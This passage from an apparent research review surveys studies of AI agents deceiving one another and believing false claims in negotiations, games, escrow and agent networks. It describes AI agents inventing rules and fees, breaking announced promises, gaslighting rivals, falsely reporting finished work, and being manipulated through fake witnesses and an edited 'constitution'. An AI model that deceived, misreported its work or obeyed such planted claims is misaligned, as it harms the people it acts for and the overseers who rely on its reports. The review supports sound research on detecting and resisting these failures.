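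| Llama 4 Scout, structured and checked | 100% | 83% | 6 points |

The number of deals improved less than it seems. The researchers read the smaller model's three conversations counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreement, which would put its success rate near 97%. Checking made the results more consistent but hardly changed their average value, and the smaller model never did much better than an even split.

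The second task was a sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. With both models, the item went to the right bidder in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled the true value every time, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once. The smaller model had little to gain from being exact, since any bid above the runner-up's wins at the same price. Still, the result shows that a rule rewarding honesty doesn't ensure that an agent will be honest.

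Signed authorisations are more developed in payments. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), defines two signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may make a particular purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The merchant first signs a description of the purchase, and the mandates include a cryptographic hash of that description, so neither side can change the price or terms afterwards without detection.

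If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise they sign a set of limits in advance, together with a key that identifies the agent. The agent later signs a specific purchase with that key, and the companies involved check that it falls within the limits. Under the specification, a language model can't control the screen on which the user gives approval, and ordinary code must do all the checking, even for a merchant that uses an AI agent.

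Mandates therefore settle claims such as "my principal has authorised this purchase", but they don't cover what the agents tell each other beforehand. If a merchant's agent falsely claims that the price will rise at midnight, the shopping agent may buy in a hurry, and every signature will still be valid. Sun and colleagues likewise argue that payment protocols in general protect a decision only after the agent has made it. The AP2 specification also leaves out how one shopping agent can pass its authority to another and how to resolve disputes using the signed records.

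### Who reports what happened?

Software can enforce the terms of a contract to sell a van, but it can't check whether the gearbox works. Someone has to report that, and the payment will be only as reliable as the report. The buyer and the seller both have a reason to misreport the van's condition. An independent mechanic could inspect it, but would charge a fee and might take a bribe.

Sun and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ERC-8183, a draft escrow standard on Ethereum. In scripted tests, an evaluator's approval was enough to release the money, regardless of the work's quality. The escrow paid for all 12 bad submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. When a program checked the work, the escrow paid for none of the bad submissions. Suppliers still depended on the evaluator to run the program, though, and the escrow paid for all 16 good submissions only when suppliers could run it themselves.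 The tasks involved computing document fingerprints, which a program can check exactly.

Most work is harder to judge. The researchers also had 14 language models evaluate 120 written answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. One of the stronger models, Qwen3.6 Plus, approved 16 of the 72 answers that people had rated below the standard and failed to approve 25 of the 48 that met it. People's ratings are imperfect too, but these errors would matter to anyone waiting for payment. The escrow software followed the evaluators' decisions, including the mistaken ones, in all 3,840 test cases.

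The gap is much narrower for claims about rules. The platform sets, enforces and records the round limit, so no one else has to confirm it. Payments within the platform's own system are also easy to confirm. Designers can therefore avoid some disputes by basing contracts on events that a trusted system already records, such as a courier's scan at the buyer's address, though a scan wouldn't detect a faulty gearbox either.

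### Do small deals justify the cost?

The obvious objection is that these devices cost more than most small deals are worth. In the earlier examples, even a perfect check of the seller's claim was worth less than $10 to the buyer, so paying an arbitrator $50 would make no sense. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable verification may be unaffordable, and Albayaydh and Zhao didn't measure how much delay or computation their checks added.

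Defenders of commitment devices can reply that the main costs are shared or small. A platform builds a log once and uses it for every sale. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues for a common standard for agents' payments because incompatible systems would each need their own integration. Honest sellers get their deposits back, and at an interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $60 for a week costs them about 12 cents.

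The platform doesn't have to check every claim. If it checked one in twenty, a deposit above $300 would deter a lie worth $15, and a deposit above $2 would deter a lie about groceries worth 10 cents.

This reply works well for rule claims on an established platform, but less well when a person has to inspect the goods. Suppose a mechanic charges $50 to inspect a van, and a seller could gain $500 by hiding a fault. Inspecting one van in twenty would cost only $2.50 per sale, but each seller would need a deposit of more than $10,000, which might be more than the van is worth. At 10% a year, tying up that much for a week would cost about $19. The scheme would still be cheaper than inspecting every van, but many private sellers couldn't raise the money. For a $20 bicycle, the same scheme could require a deposit of up to $400, and inspecting every bicycle would cost more than the bicycles are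 worth, so the buyer's agent has to decide whether to believe the seller.

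## How often do AI agents make false claims to one another?

To decide whether to believe the seller, the buyer's agent needs to know how often sellers make such a claim when it is false. The threshold rule takes this rate as given. Researchers have started to measure it, and their results range from 0% to nearly 100%, partly because they count different things. Some count lies per message, while others count the share of conversations that contain a lie or the share of announcements that the speaker doesn't follow. They also differ in how they decide that a claim is false, and in whether they can tell a lie from a mistake.

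### Invented rules and limits

In *PieArena*, thirteen models from 2025 negotiated against one another over the price of a service, a job offer and a technology licence. GPT-5 then read each transcript along with both sides' private instructions, and counted a lie whenever a speaker stated as fact something made-up or contrary to those instructions. For example, claiming that a signing bonus had no cap counted as a lie if the instructions set one, but a vague remark such as "budget is tight" did not.

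Gemini 3 Pro told an average of 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 told 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 0.32 and Grok 4 told 0.11. At GPT-5.2's rate, a negotiator that sends six messages tells about two lies. These figures include every kind of lie the judge looked for, so they are only an upper limit on the rate of lies about shared rules.

The rate of lying also depended on what was being negotiated. o4-mini told 0.06 lies per message when negotiating several issues and 0.47 when negotiating only price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0.23 to 0.50. The researchers suggest that haggling over price leaves negotiators with little to argue from except claims nobody can check, such as those about costs, urgency and rival quotes. That is plausible, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 0.48 to 0.24.

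How often a model lied also depended on the software around it. When the researchers added private steps for tracking the negotiation and planning the next move, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 0.27 to 0.19 lies per message, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.33 to 0.46. So knowing which model a counterparty runs on is not enough to predict how often it will lie.

Lying was associated with slightly better results. In deals over several issues, one extra lie per message went with 3.2 percentage points more of the joint gain. This is only a correlation, but developers who train agents purely on negotiating results have some reason to worry that they may be rewarding lies.

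The judging is a weak point. Two people who counted the lies in 96 transcripts agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.64), and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with their average. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates, since it hardly changed when the researchers excluded each judge's scores for models from its own company. The judge also could not tell a bluff from a misreading of the instructions.

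*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* comes closer to separating the two. Eighteen models each played a company's service agent talking to a simulated customer run on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers scored a model only on cases where it had first shown that it knew what the company owed. They then ran the same cases under three conditions: no conflict of interest, a private incentive to deny the customer's claim, and an instruction to deny it and give a false reason. The table gives the share of conversations with at least one false claim for six of the models, averaged over customers who began with high, medium and low trust.

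| Model | No conflict | Incentive only | Instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1% | 53% | 86% |

The eighteen models averaged about 24% with the incentive alone and 69% with the instruction. Without a conflict of interest, none of the sixteen models with published figures went above 2.1%. The cases and the judge were the same each time, so confusion about the policy can explain only a small part of the difference, even for invented fees, deadlines and required steps.

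The judge also made mistakes here, and human reviewers rejected about 9% of the lies it reported. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under the incentive alone, it also told the customer at some point about the option the company owed them. Excluding those conversations lowers the average for fifteen of the models from 21.9% to 14.7%.

Some cases are hard to classify. When given only the incentive, Claude Opus 4.8 told a bank customer that charges can be disputed at any time. This false claim about a rule could have been an honest mistake or an attempt to stall the customer. It is easier to classify Claude Sonnet 5's false statement that the deadline for an insurance appeal had passed, because the researchers had told the model to deceive.

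The 24% figure covers every kind of false claim in a whole conversation, so an agent can't put it directly into the threshold rule. If 24% of sellers falsely announced a cut from six rounds to four, the chance that the van seller's message is true would be about 0.18, and the buyer's agent should ignore it. If only one false claim in five concerned the round limit, the rate would be about 5%, the chance would be about 0.5, and the agent should act on the message. Neither study reports how often agents invent a particular rule, which is the rate the buyer's agent needs.

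### False accounts of the board

State claims are often easier to check afterwards, because a game or simulation keeps a record of its state. In January 2026, a researcher published the results of 162 games of So Long Sucker, a four-player game that the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Players form alliances but must eventually betray their allies to win. The models playing were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

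Gemini repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them, then announced that the bank had closed. It also told rivals "You're hallucinating" 36 times and "Look at the board" 89 times, often to dismiss accurate objections.

In the sixteen games against copies of itself, Gemini never mentioned the bank and almost stopped using the dismissive phrases. The copies agreed to take turns instead, and mentioned their "rotation protocol" 377 times. The researcher concluded that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with equals. Alternatively, copies of one model may tend to propose the same plan, which would make it easy to agree on taking turns.

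The models could also write private notes, and the researcher found 107 cases in which a note contradicted what the model said in public. In one, a model planned to team up with one player to eliminate another, while publicly inviting the intended victim to work with it. These contradictions are good evidence of lying, but counting them misses any lie that the notes don't reveal. GPT-OSS never used the notes, so this method couldn't detect any lies it told.

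Other false statements about the board look like errors. One person who tried the game reported that Kimi repeatedly misstated who held what, and that it claimed this person had eliminated players when everyone was still in the game. Some of the 36 accusations may therefore have been true, because Kimi might have been hallucinating when a rival said it was.

This was one person's project, and Gemini's opponents were weaker, at least in the longer games, where it won 90% of the time. It won only 9% of the short games. The results show what kinds of false claims about state a model can make up, but they are a poor guide to how often a counterparty in a market will make them.

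### Announced intentions

An agent that announces its next move and then does something else may have lied or changed its mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish the two. Five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would announce and do. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose an action.

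The researchers called it premeditated when an agent broke its word after planning to act differently from what it announced. If the agent announced its real plan but then acted differently, it may have reconsidered after hearing the others.

They tested three models in six games. Every model kept its word far more often in some games than in others.

| Model | Broken announcements in a low-rate game | Broken announcements in a high-rate game |
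|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 62% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (Weakest Link) | 97% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 99% (El Farol Bar) |

The incentives explain some of this. In Weakest Link, effort reduces a player's payoff, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who promises a lot and does little gains nothing by it, because its own low effort sets the reward. Farrell and Rabin's account of cheap talk would predict more honesty in such a game. In Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal and would like the others to order the cheap one.

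GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced the cheap meal in that game and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which earned each of them about 3 points a round, compared with 2 for the GPT-5.2 agents. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't show that anyone was harmed. A listener who knew either model's habit could also still use its announcements to predict its orders, by assuming the opposite.

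Where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the cases were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Asking agents to plan their actions and announcements separately may also have suggested to them that the two could differ.

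The rate of broken announcements also changed with experience. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of Diner's Dilemma and 6% in the second. In Public Goods, where players are tempted to free-ride on one another's contributions, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke at least 97% of their announcements in the first round and at most 10% by the ninth. The much higher first-round rates are more relevant to one-off dealings, such as most used-van sales.

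Agents sometimes became more honest without behaving better. In a Diner's Dilemma group that included both Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, both at first announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were still ordering the expensive meal but announcing it truthfully.

Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to order the cheap meal when the other agents said they would order it. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Llama appeared to treat an announcement as a commitment, while the other models appeared to treat it as nonbinding.

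*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), an earlier experiment with the same six games, shows how much the design matters. Nine models received announcements that the researchers had written for them and did something else in 56.6% of scenarios. The models hadn't chosen these promises, so breaking them is weak evidence of dishonesty. In most cases, they either didn't mention the announcement in their reasoning or mentioned it without noting that they were departing from it. GPT-5 mini didn't mention the announcement in its reasoning in 83% of the cases where it broke one.

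Shi also found that models broke their promises 73% of the time on average when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. For a counterparty with opposing interests, the relevant figure is 38%, which is still high.

### Reports of finished work

When an agent reports that it has completed a task, the listener can sometimes inspect the result. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, checked such reports from five agent configurations on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs graded mostly by scripts. They noted whether each agent claimed success in its final message, then ran the task's own grader again on the saved output. They counted a claim of success as false if the second grading confirmed that the work had failed. If they couldn't repeat the grading,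 they left the claim unconfirmed.

Repeating the grading guards against errors in the official record, which studies of lying easily overlook. The researchers found errors in both directions, including recorded passes that the same grader scored at zero when they ran it again. An agent that truthfully reported success would look like a liar if the grader had mistakenly failed it.

All five configurations made some false claims of completion. Sediqin and colleagues call these claims lies, but say their method shows only that a report was false, not that the agent knew it was false. An agent might have misread its own test results, for example. The agents also reported to an evaluator, not to another agent, but an agent that delegates work gets the same kind of message and often has no grader to check it with.

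An agent's report of success can be true of one run and still mislead, because the agent may fail the same task on the next run. Of 84 recorded passes, only 19 met all four of the researchers' conditions: a second grading confirmed the pass, the agent's answer could be traced to real work, its report contained no serious false claim, and five repeat runs gave consistent results. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and failure when the agent tried them again.

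Asking another model whether a report sounds right is a poor substitute for checking the work. Sediqin and colleagues describe earlier research that found model judges put too much weight on confident language. The best judge scored no higher than 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

### From games to ordinary cooperation

Most of these rates come from situations in which a false claim could bring some benefit, so they would mislead an agent that applied them to a colleague. In the customer-service study, which gives the most direct evidence, DeepSeek V4 Pro made false claims in about half of its conversations when the company stood to gain and in about 2% when it didn't. An agent that assumed the higher rate everywhere would reject many true statements.

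Games can also encourage deception in ways that ordinary work doesn't. Betrayal is part of So Long Sucker, as bluffing is part of poker. In *When Agents Lie*, agents were instructed to maximise their outcome, and the rules required them to announce something every round, so they could not stay silent. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

But cooperation doesn't guarantee accuracy. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, studied agents running on GPT-5.4 that gathered resources for a settlement. The agents could send one another any message or none, and their instructions didn't mention deception or strategy. The researchers compared the messages with each agent's own record of what it had observed, so they didn't blame an agent for not knowing facts it had never seen.

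The share of messages classed as deceptive was 28.7% when all the agents shared the same goals, 21.7% when they competed and 19.3% when the group was mixed. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from the early rounds to the late ones, as the settlement's supplies ran down.

The count included omissions and misleading emphasis as well as false statements, so it doesn't show that allies lie more than rivals. Agents with shared goals had about four rounds of unplanned deception for every round of planned deception, while competitors had the reverse ratio. Much of the allies' deception may have been careless reporting under pressure. Competitors also tended to stop communicating and hoard resources, which widened the gap between the two groups when the researchers measured deception per opportunity instead of per message.

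In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents planned to deceive, depending on the group, they withheld what they knew and sent no deceptive message. A listener that tracked only false statements would have detected no deception by many of these agents.

For the two agents assembling a shared dataset, the main risk is error. An agent that says it has switched to day-first dates has no reason to lie, but it may have converted only half the rows. The other agent can check the claim by opening the file, without considering the first agent's motives.

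## How easily do AI agents believe false claims from other agents?

How much harm a false claim causes depends on how readily the agent receiving it believes it. Researchers have measured this by having a judge rate how trusting an agent seems, counting the agent's wrong decisions, or comparing its decisions when it is and isn't told a lie. These measures can give different results, and an agent that seems trusting may suffer no harm from it.

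### Trusting bargainers who got good prices

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran their grocery game under four conditions: both agents knew each other's price limit, only the seller knew both limits, only the buyer knew both, or each agent knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a price both could accept. Each of five models played 80 games per condition against a copy of itself.

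GPT-5.2 was then given both limits and the transcripts, and it scored the uninformed agents' credulity from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the agent ignored the other side's claims, 2 means it evaluated them critically, and 4 means it trusted them even against its own interest. When only one side was uninformed, that side averaged between 2.25 and 2.69. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, on a scale where 1 means misleading but technically true.

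| Model | Credulity, uninformed buyer | Credulity, uninformed seller | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 2.59 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 2.51 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 2.69 | 58% | 64% |

The gain is the difference between the two limits. If a buyer would pay up to $2.40 for the rice and a seller would accept $1.80, a deal creates a gain of 60 cents, and the price determines how they split it. Game theory predicts that an agent that knows both limits will get most of the gain, but in these games the uninformed agent got more than half with every model.

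Most of this comes from the opening offers. With the limits above, a buyer would typically have opened at about $1.87, just above the seller's limit, if both sides knew everything. An uninformed buyer would typically have opened at $1.38, about a fifth of the way into the seller's possible range and too low for the seller to accept. About two-thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the other side's true limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew everything. The uninformed agents then conceded more, but still finished ahead because they had started so far away. Informed agents opened more softly and also conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible and preferred to settle.

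The misleading messages don't seem to have helped the informed sellers who sent them. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's games, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half.

A high credulity score is poor evidence that an agent loses money, because an agent that bids low can believe all the seller's claims about its costs and still get a good price. But bidding low only works if the agent has enough rounds to move from an extreme opening offer to an acceptable one. A false claim that the next round is the last would hurt the agent more than a false claim about costs, because it would push the agent to concede all at once.

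The scores are also uncertain. A second judge, GLM 5.2, rated uninformed buyers slightly below 2 for three of the five models, though it also rated uninformed sellers above 2. Across all the experiments, the two judges gave the same credulity score 64% of the time for buyers and 55% for sellers. Their honesty scores agreed more closely.

### What training for profit changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. The agent's reward was its share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal, with no separate reward or penalty for lying.

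When trained buyers knew the seller's limit and the seller didn't know theirs, they moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the available gain, and their honesty score fell by 0.35 points. When the roles were reversed, trained sellers gained 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm, and their honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money by trading.

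Training had mixed effects on trust. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by about 0.11 points, in about ten separate training runs. Training only the seller made sellers less credulous, by 0.40 or 0.65 points. This may be because the trained sellers relied on extreme offers, and a seller that holds out for an extreme price will seem sceptical whatever it believes. The trained buyers relied more on messages. When the researchers removed the messages in the condition the buyers had trained for, one version lost almost all of its price advantage.

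Training both roles together reduced the number of deals and, in some conditions, total gains. The researchers trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might respond differently. But developers shouldn't assume that an agent trained to make money will also learn to doubt its counterparties.

### Working out which scout lies

An agent in a one-off deal has little chance to learn whom to trust. Anthropic tested what models do when they have that chance in the four-scout experiment described earlier. One of the scouts lies, and the researchers never told the listening agent that a source might be unreliable.

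They compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" also averages them all until two other scouts have contradicted the liar, and then ignores the liar's reports.

Suppose three scouts report that traffic on the north road is moving at 50 km/h, while the liar reports 20. All four agree that traffic on the south road is moving at 45. Averaging the reports gives 42.5 for the north road, so the listener takes the slower south road. If the listener ignores the liar, it correctly takes the north road.

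As the bad scout lied more often, most models chose the wrong route more often. Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Guessing between the two routes would score 0.5. Newer models generally came closer to perfect play, so results from older models may overstate how credulous current ones are.

The test measured whether a model could find a liar through contradictions alone, since the listener knew nothing about the scouts' motives. The van buyer's agent, by contrast, knows why the seller might lie, but it has only one report about the new limit and no other report to compare it with. Ignoring unusual reports can also be a mistake, since Anthropic also found that groups of agents often overlooked true information that only one member had.

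### Lies worked better than threats

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to change another's decision by persuasion, deception or coercion. The researchers told the first agent which approach to use, so the results show how well each approach works, not how often agents would choose it.

In three of the tasks, the second agent had to check a proposal against a written policy and approve or reject it. The proposal always had a flaw that justified rejecting it. In a fourth task, two agents acting for different people negotiated a meeting time. In the comparison runs for that task, the first agent had instructions to negotiate fairly.

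| Instruction to the first agent | Rise in approval rate | Got its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19 points | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 31 points | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 6 points | 54% | 45% |

Agents that negotiated fairly got their preferred time in 2.7% of runs. Persuasion and coercion often led to no meeting because the first agent turned down compromises. Deception rarely caused this problem. The 45% figure for coercion may be too high because those negotiations had fewer turns.

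Approvals may have risen partly because the influencing agent could try again after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the first decision.

Smith and colleagues also recorded the agents' tactics. Appeals to authority appeared in 87% of the persuasion runs, and false statements of fact appeared in 77% of the deception runs. Deception runs with a false statement ended in approval 43% of the time, compared with 27% for those without one. These figures don't show which tactics worked, because the researchers didn't assign tactics at random and the runs may have differed in other ways.

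Lies were hard to keep out of the other approaches. The persuasion instructions prohibited fabrication, but 57% of the persuasion runs in the approval tasks contained a false claim. Those runs produced 62% of the approvals under persuasion, so honest argument may be less effective than it appears in the table.

The second agents were much better at resisting threats. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it did not affect their decision. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. A developer who tests an agent only against threats could therefore overestimate how well it would resist a plausible lie.

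Some of the agents also accepted claims that nobody in the conversation could check. In a code-review task, some deception runs won approval without a provably false statement. Most of these relied partly on claims about how the software would be deployed. The first agent had no way of knowing whether these claims were true, but the reviewer repeated them as facts. The researchers left them out of their count of false claims because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. The buyer's agent can't check the van seller's announcement either, at least until it can reach the platform.

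In the fifth task, agents collaborated on research. Persuasion made the second agent substantially change direction 21 percentage points more often than in the comparison runs. Some influencing models had large effects and others almost none, so an agent that resists one model may still be persuaded by another.

### How one stubborn agent sways a group

An agent can also come to believe a false claim because its peers do. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and argue against anyone who disagreed.

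The researchers measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer had abandoned it by the end. They used only questions that the group answered correctly when no attacker was present. In groups of six, the attacker's position made a large difference:

- When every message passed through the attacker, 65% of the initially correct answers became wrong.
- When all the agents could talk to one another, 33% did.
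- When the attacker could talk only to an honest agent at the centre, 24% did.

These figures are averages over six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave agents instructions that made them more or less agreeable, so the percentages partly reflect those instructions.

Abedini and colleagues explain the results with a model of human opinion from the social sciences. In each round, an agent's belief becomes:

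γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × neighbours' average belief]

Here γ is how strongly the agent holds to its initial belief, and α is how much it resists its peers. Both range from 0 to 1. The neighbours' average gives more weight to those the agent trusts more.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the round limit is six, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5. It hears only from a stubborn agent that insists the limit is four. Its confidence falls to 54% after one round and about 40% after two, then settles at 30%. If γ were 0, its confidence would halve every round and approach zero.

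The stubborn agent provided no new evidence after its first message. A careful listener would give the tenth repetition almost no weight, because a stubborn agent would repeat itself whether or not it was right. Yet the agents' beliefs changed much as if they were averaging opinions, although they weren't calculating the formula. The formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in their reported beliefs, depending on the model and the type of question, and predicted the last three rounds fairly well from the earlier ones.

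### Borrowed reputations and false witnesses

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes similar problems on a live internal platform. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had spent weeks posting on forums, exchanging messages and trading. Their models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants. Other agents' votes and comments determined each agent's reputation.

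In one test, the researchers got an agent with a good reputation to post a false accusation against another agent, and prompted a few others to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, although 108 of the comments came from the agent that posted it. Some of the other agents invented details that seemed to confirm the accusation. One agent objected that the discussion was a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The researchers never posted the accusation under their own name, so they risked only the posting agent's reputation.

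In another test, several accounts that appeared independent vouched for one another's false claim about an official audit. Many agents tried to verify the claim, but they asked accounts that the researchers controlled. One agent reported completing a verification that did not appear in the platform's logs. These agents counted witnesses without asking whether the witnesses were independent.

Other agents weren't fooled. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential". A few also began posting warnings, and agents that had read the warnings later refused attacks that had worked before. Agents can therefore spread caution to each other as well as false beliefs.

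These case studies show that a network of agents can make a weak claim look well supported, but they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Microsoft Research doesn't report how often most of the attacks succeeded, and the older models on the platform may have been easier to fool than current ones.

### False claims about rules

None of these experiments directly tested whether an agent believes a counterparty's false claim about their shared rules. The bargaining agents misstated their price limits, the scout misreported facts such as road speeds, and the stubborn agent defended wrong answers. The false audit came closer, because an official audit implies a duty to cooperate. But it didn't involve a change to rules that both sides were already following.

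In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents a false rule. The 20 agents, running on GPT-5 mini, built up industry and military forces while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers wrote in the agents' instructions that green industry could regenerate the resource, but green industry only slowed its decline.

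The false rule came from the game's designers, not another player. An agent has little choice but to trust its own instructions about how a game works, just as the van buyer's agent has to trust the platform's rules page, so believing such a rule isn't credulity toward other agents.

The researchers also describe no comparison group that knew the true rule, so the experiment can't show how much the false one changed the agents' behaviour. In one version, they told the agents each turn how much of the resource remained, so an attentive agent could have noticed that the total never rose. With or without this information, every game that started with a small stock ended in collapse, and every game that started with a large stock ended with several survivors. In the large-stock games, agents that could see the total left 57% of the stock at the end, compared with 73% for agents that couldn't,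 although the paper's abstract describes the opposite effect. There were only five games of each kind.

The players also made claims to one another by announcing whom they planned to attack. Even without permission to lie, 44% of the time they didn't do what they had announced. Most of these cases were empty threats or attacks on a different target, and players rarely promised peace and then attacked. Bhandary and colleagues found that groups whose members could make announcements were less likely to exhaust the resource. This suggests that the announcements influenced decisions, but the researchers didn't measure how often players believed them.

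The best evidence about false rule claims is still the handful of cases in *Agents of Chaos*, including one in which an agent removed people from a server because an outsider had edited its "constitution". These cases show that agents make this mistake, but not how often.

### Why do agents believe false claims?

Some of this belief may be reasonable. Most messages agents receive are probably true, and under the threshold rule, an agent that expects few lies should act on most claims. Three of the four scouts in the traffic example were honest, so trusting the first report was a good bet. The agent's mistake was to keep trusting the liar after others had contradicted it. Expecting few lies can't explain that mistake by itself, because the agent should have revised its estimate of how often others lie.

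One explanation, from Anthropic, is that developers usually test models in settings where the only objective is to do what a user asks, so the models get little experience with people who want to exploit them. This is consistent with agents on Microsoft's platform following strangers' requests, but it doesn't explain as well why agents believe false claims. If agents just did what others wanted, threats should have worked about as well as lies in the experiments by Smith and colleagues, but they worked much less well. Newer Claude models also got better at finding the lying scout, even though following instructions is still central to their work. A stronger test would compare the same model before and after it learned to follow instructions.

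Another explanation comes from linguistics. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how to make agents more vigilant, cites work by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky that connects models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs with accommodation, which means a listener going along with something the speaker takes for granted. If a colleague says that she has to collect her sister from the airport, most people accept that she has a sister without questioning it. This keeps conversations moving and usually does no harm.

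Accommodation could strongly affect how agents respond to claims about rules. The van seller might ask, "Since the limit is now four rounds, what's your best price?" An agent that answers with a price has accepted the new limit without deciding whether to believe it. If accommodation is an important cause of credulity, agents should accept a false limit more often when a question assumes it than when the seller states it directly. None of these experiments compared the two forms.

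## What does too much doubt cost?

An agent that distrusts other agents will also reject some true claims. In the van sale, a buyer's agent that wrongly dismisses the new limit saves its best bid for a fifth round, but bidding ends after the fourth.

*Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knew which room was the "death room" and could warn three others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent behaved honestly, 44% of the agents that expressed scepticism about its warnings entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%.

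The agents decided for themselves whether to doubt, so something other than doubt may explain part of the gap. The researchers checked whether agents doubted a warning because the group's plan had already assigned them the room it concerned. Only 15 of the 237 agents had been assigned that room, and they were less sceptical than the rest.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Doubt can also stop a group from using what its members know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts known to everyone favour a wrong option, and facts known only to individual members favour the right one.

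*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four agents choose a refuge. All four know that the city across the bridge has hotels with supplies, that the town beyond the tunnel has shelter and volunteers, and that the hill has only a school with little privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the hill, but no agent can work this out alone.

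Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

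Li and colleagues had found a similar gap in fifteen earlier models from other companies. Across 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. Human groups also fell short on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%.

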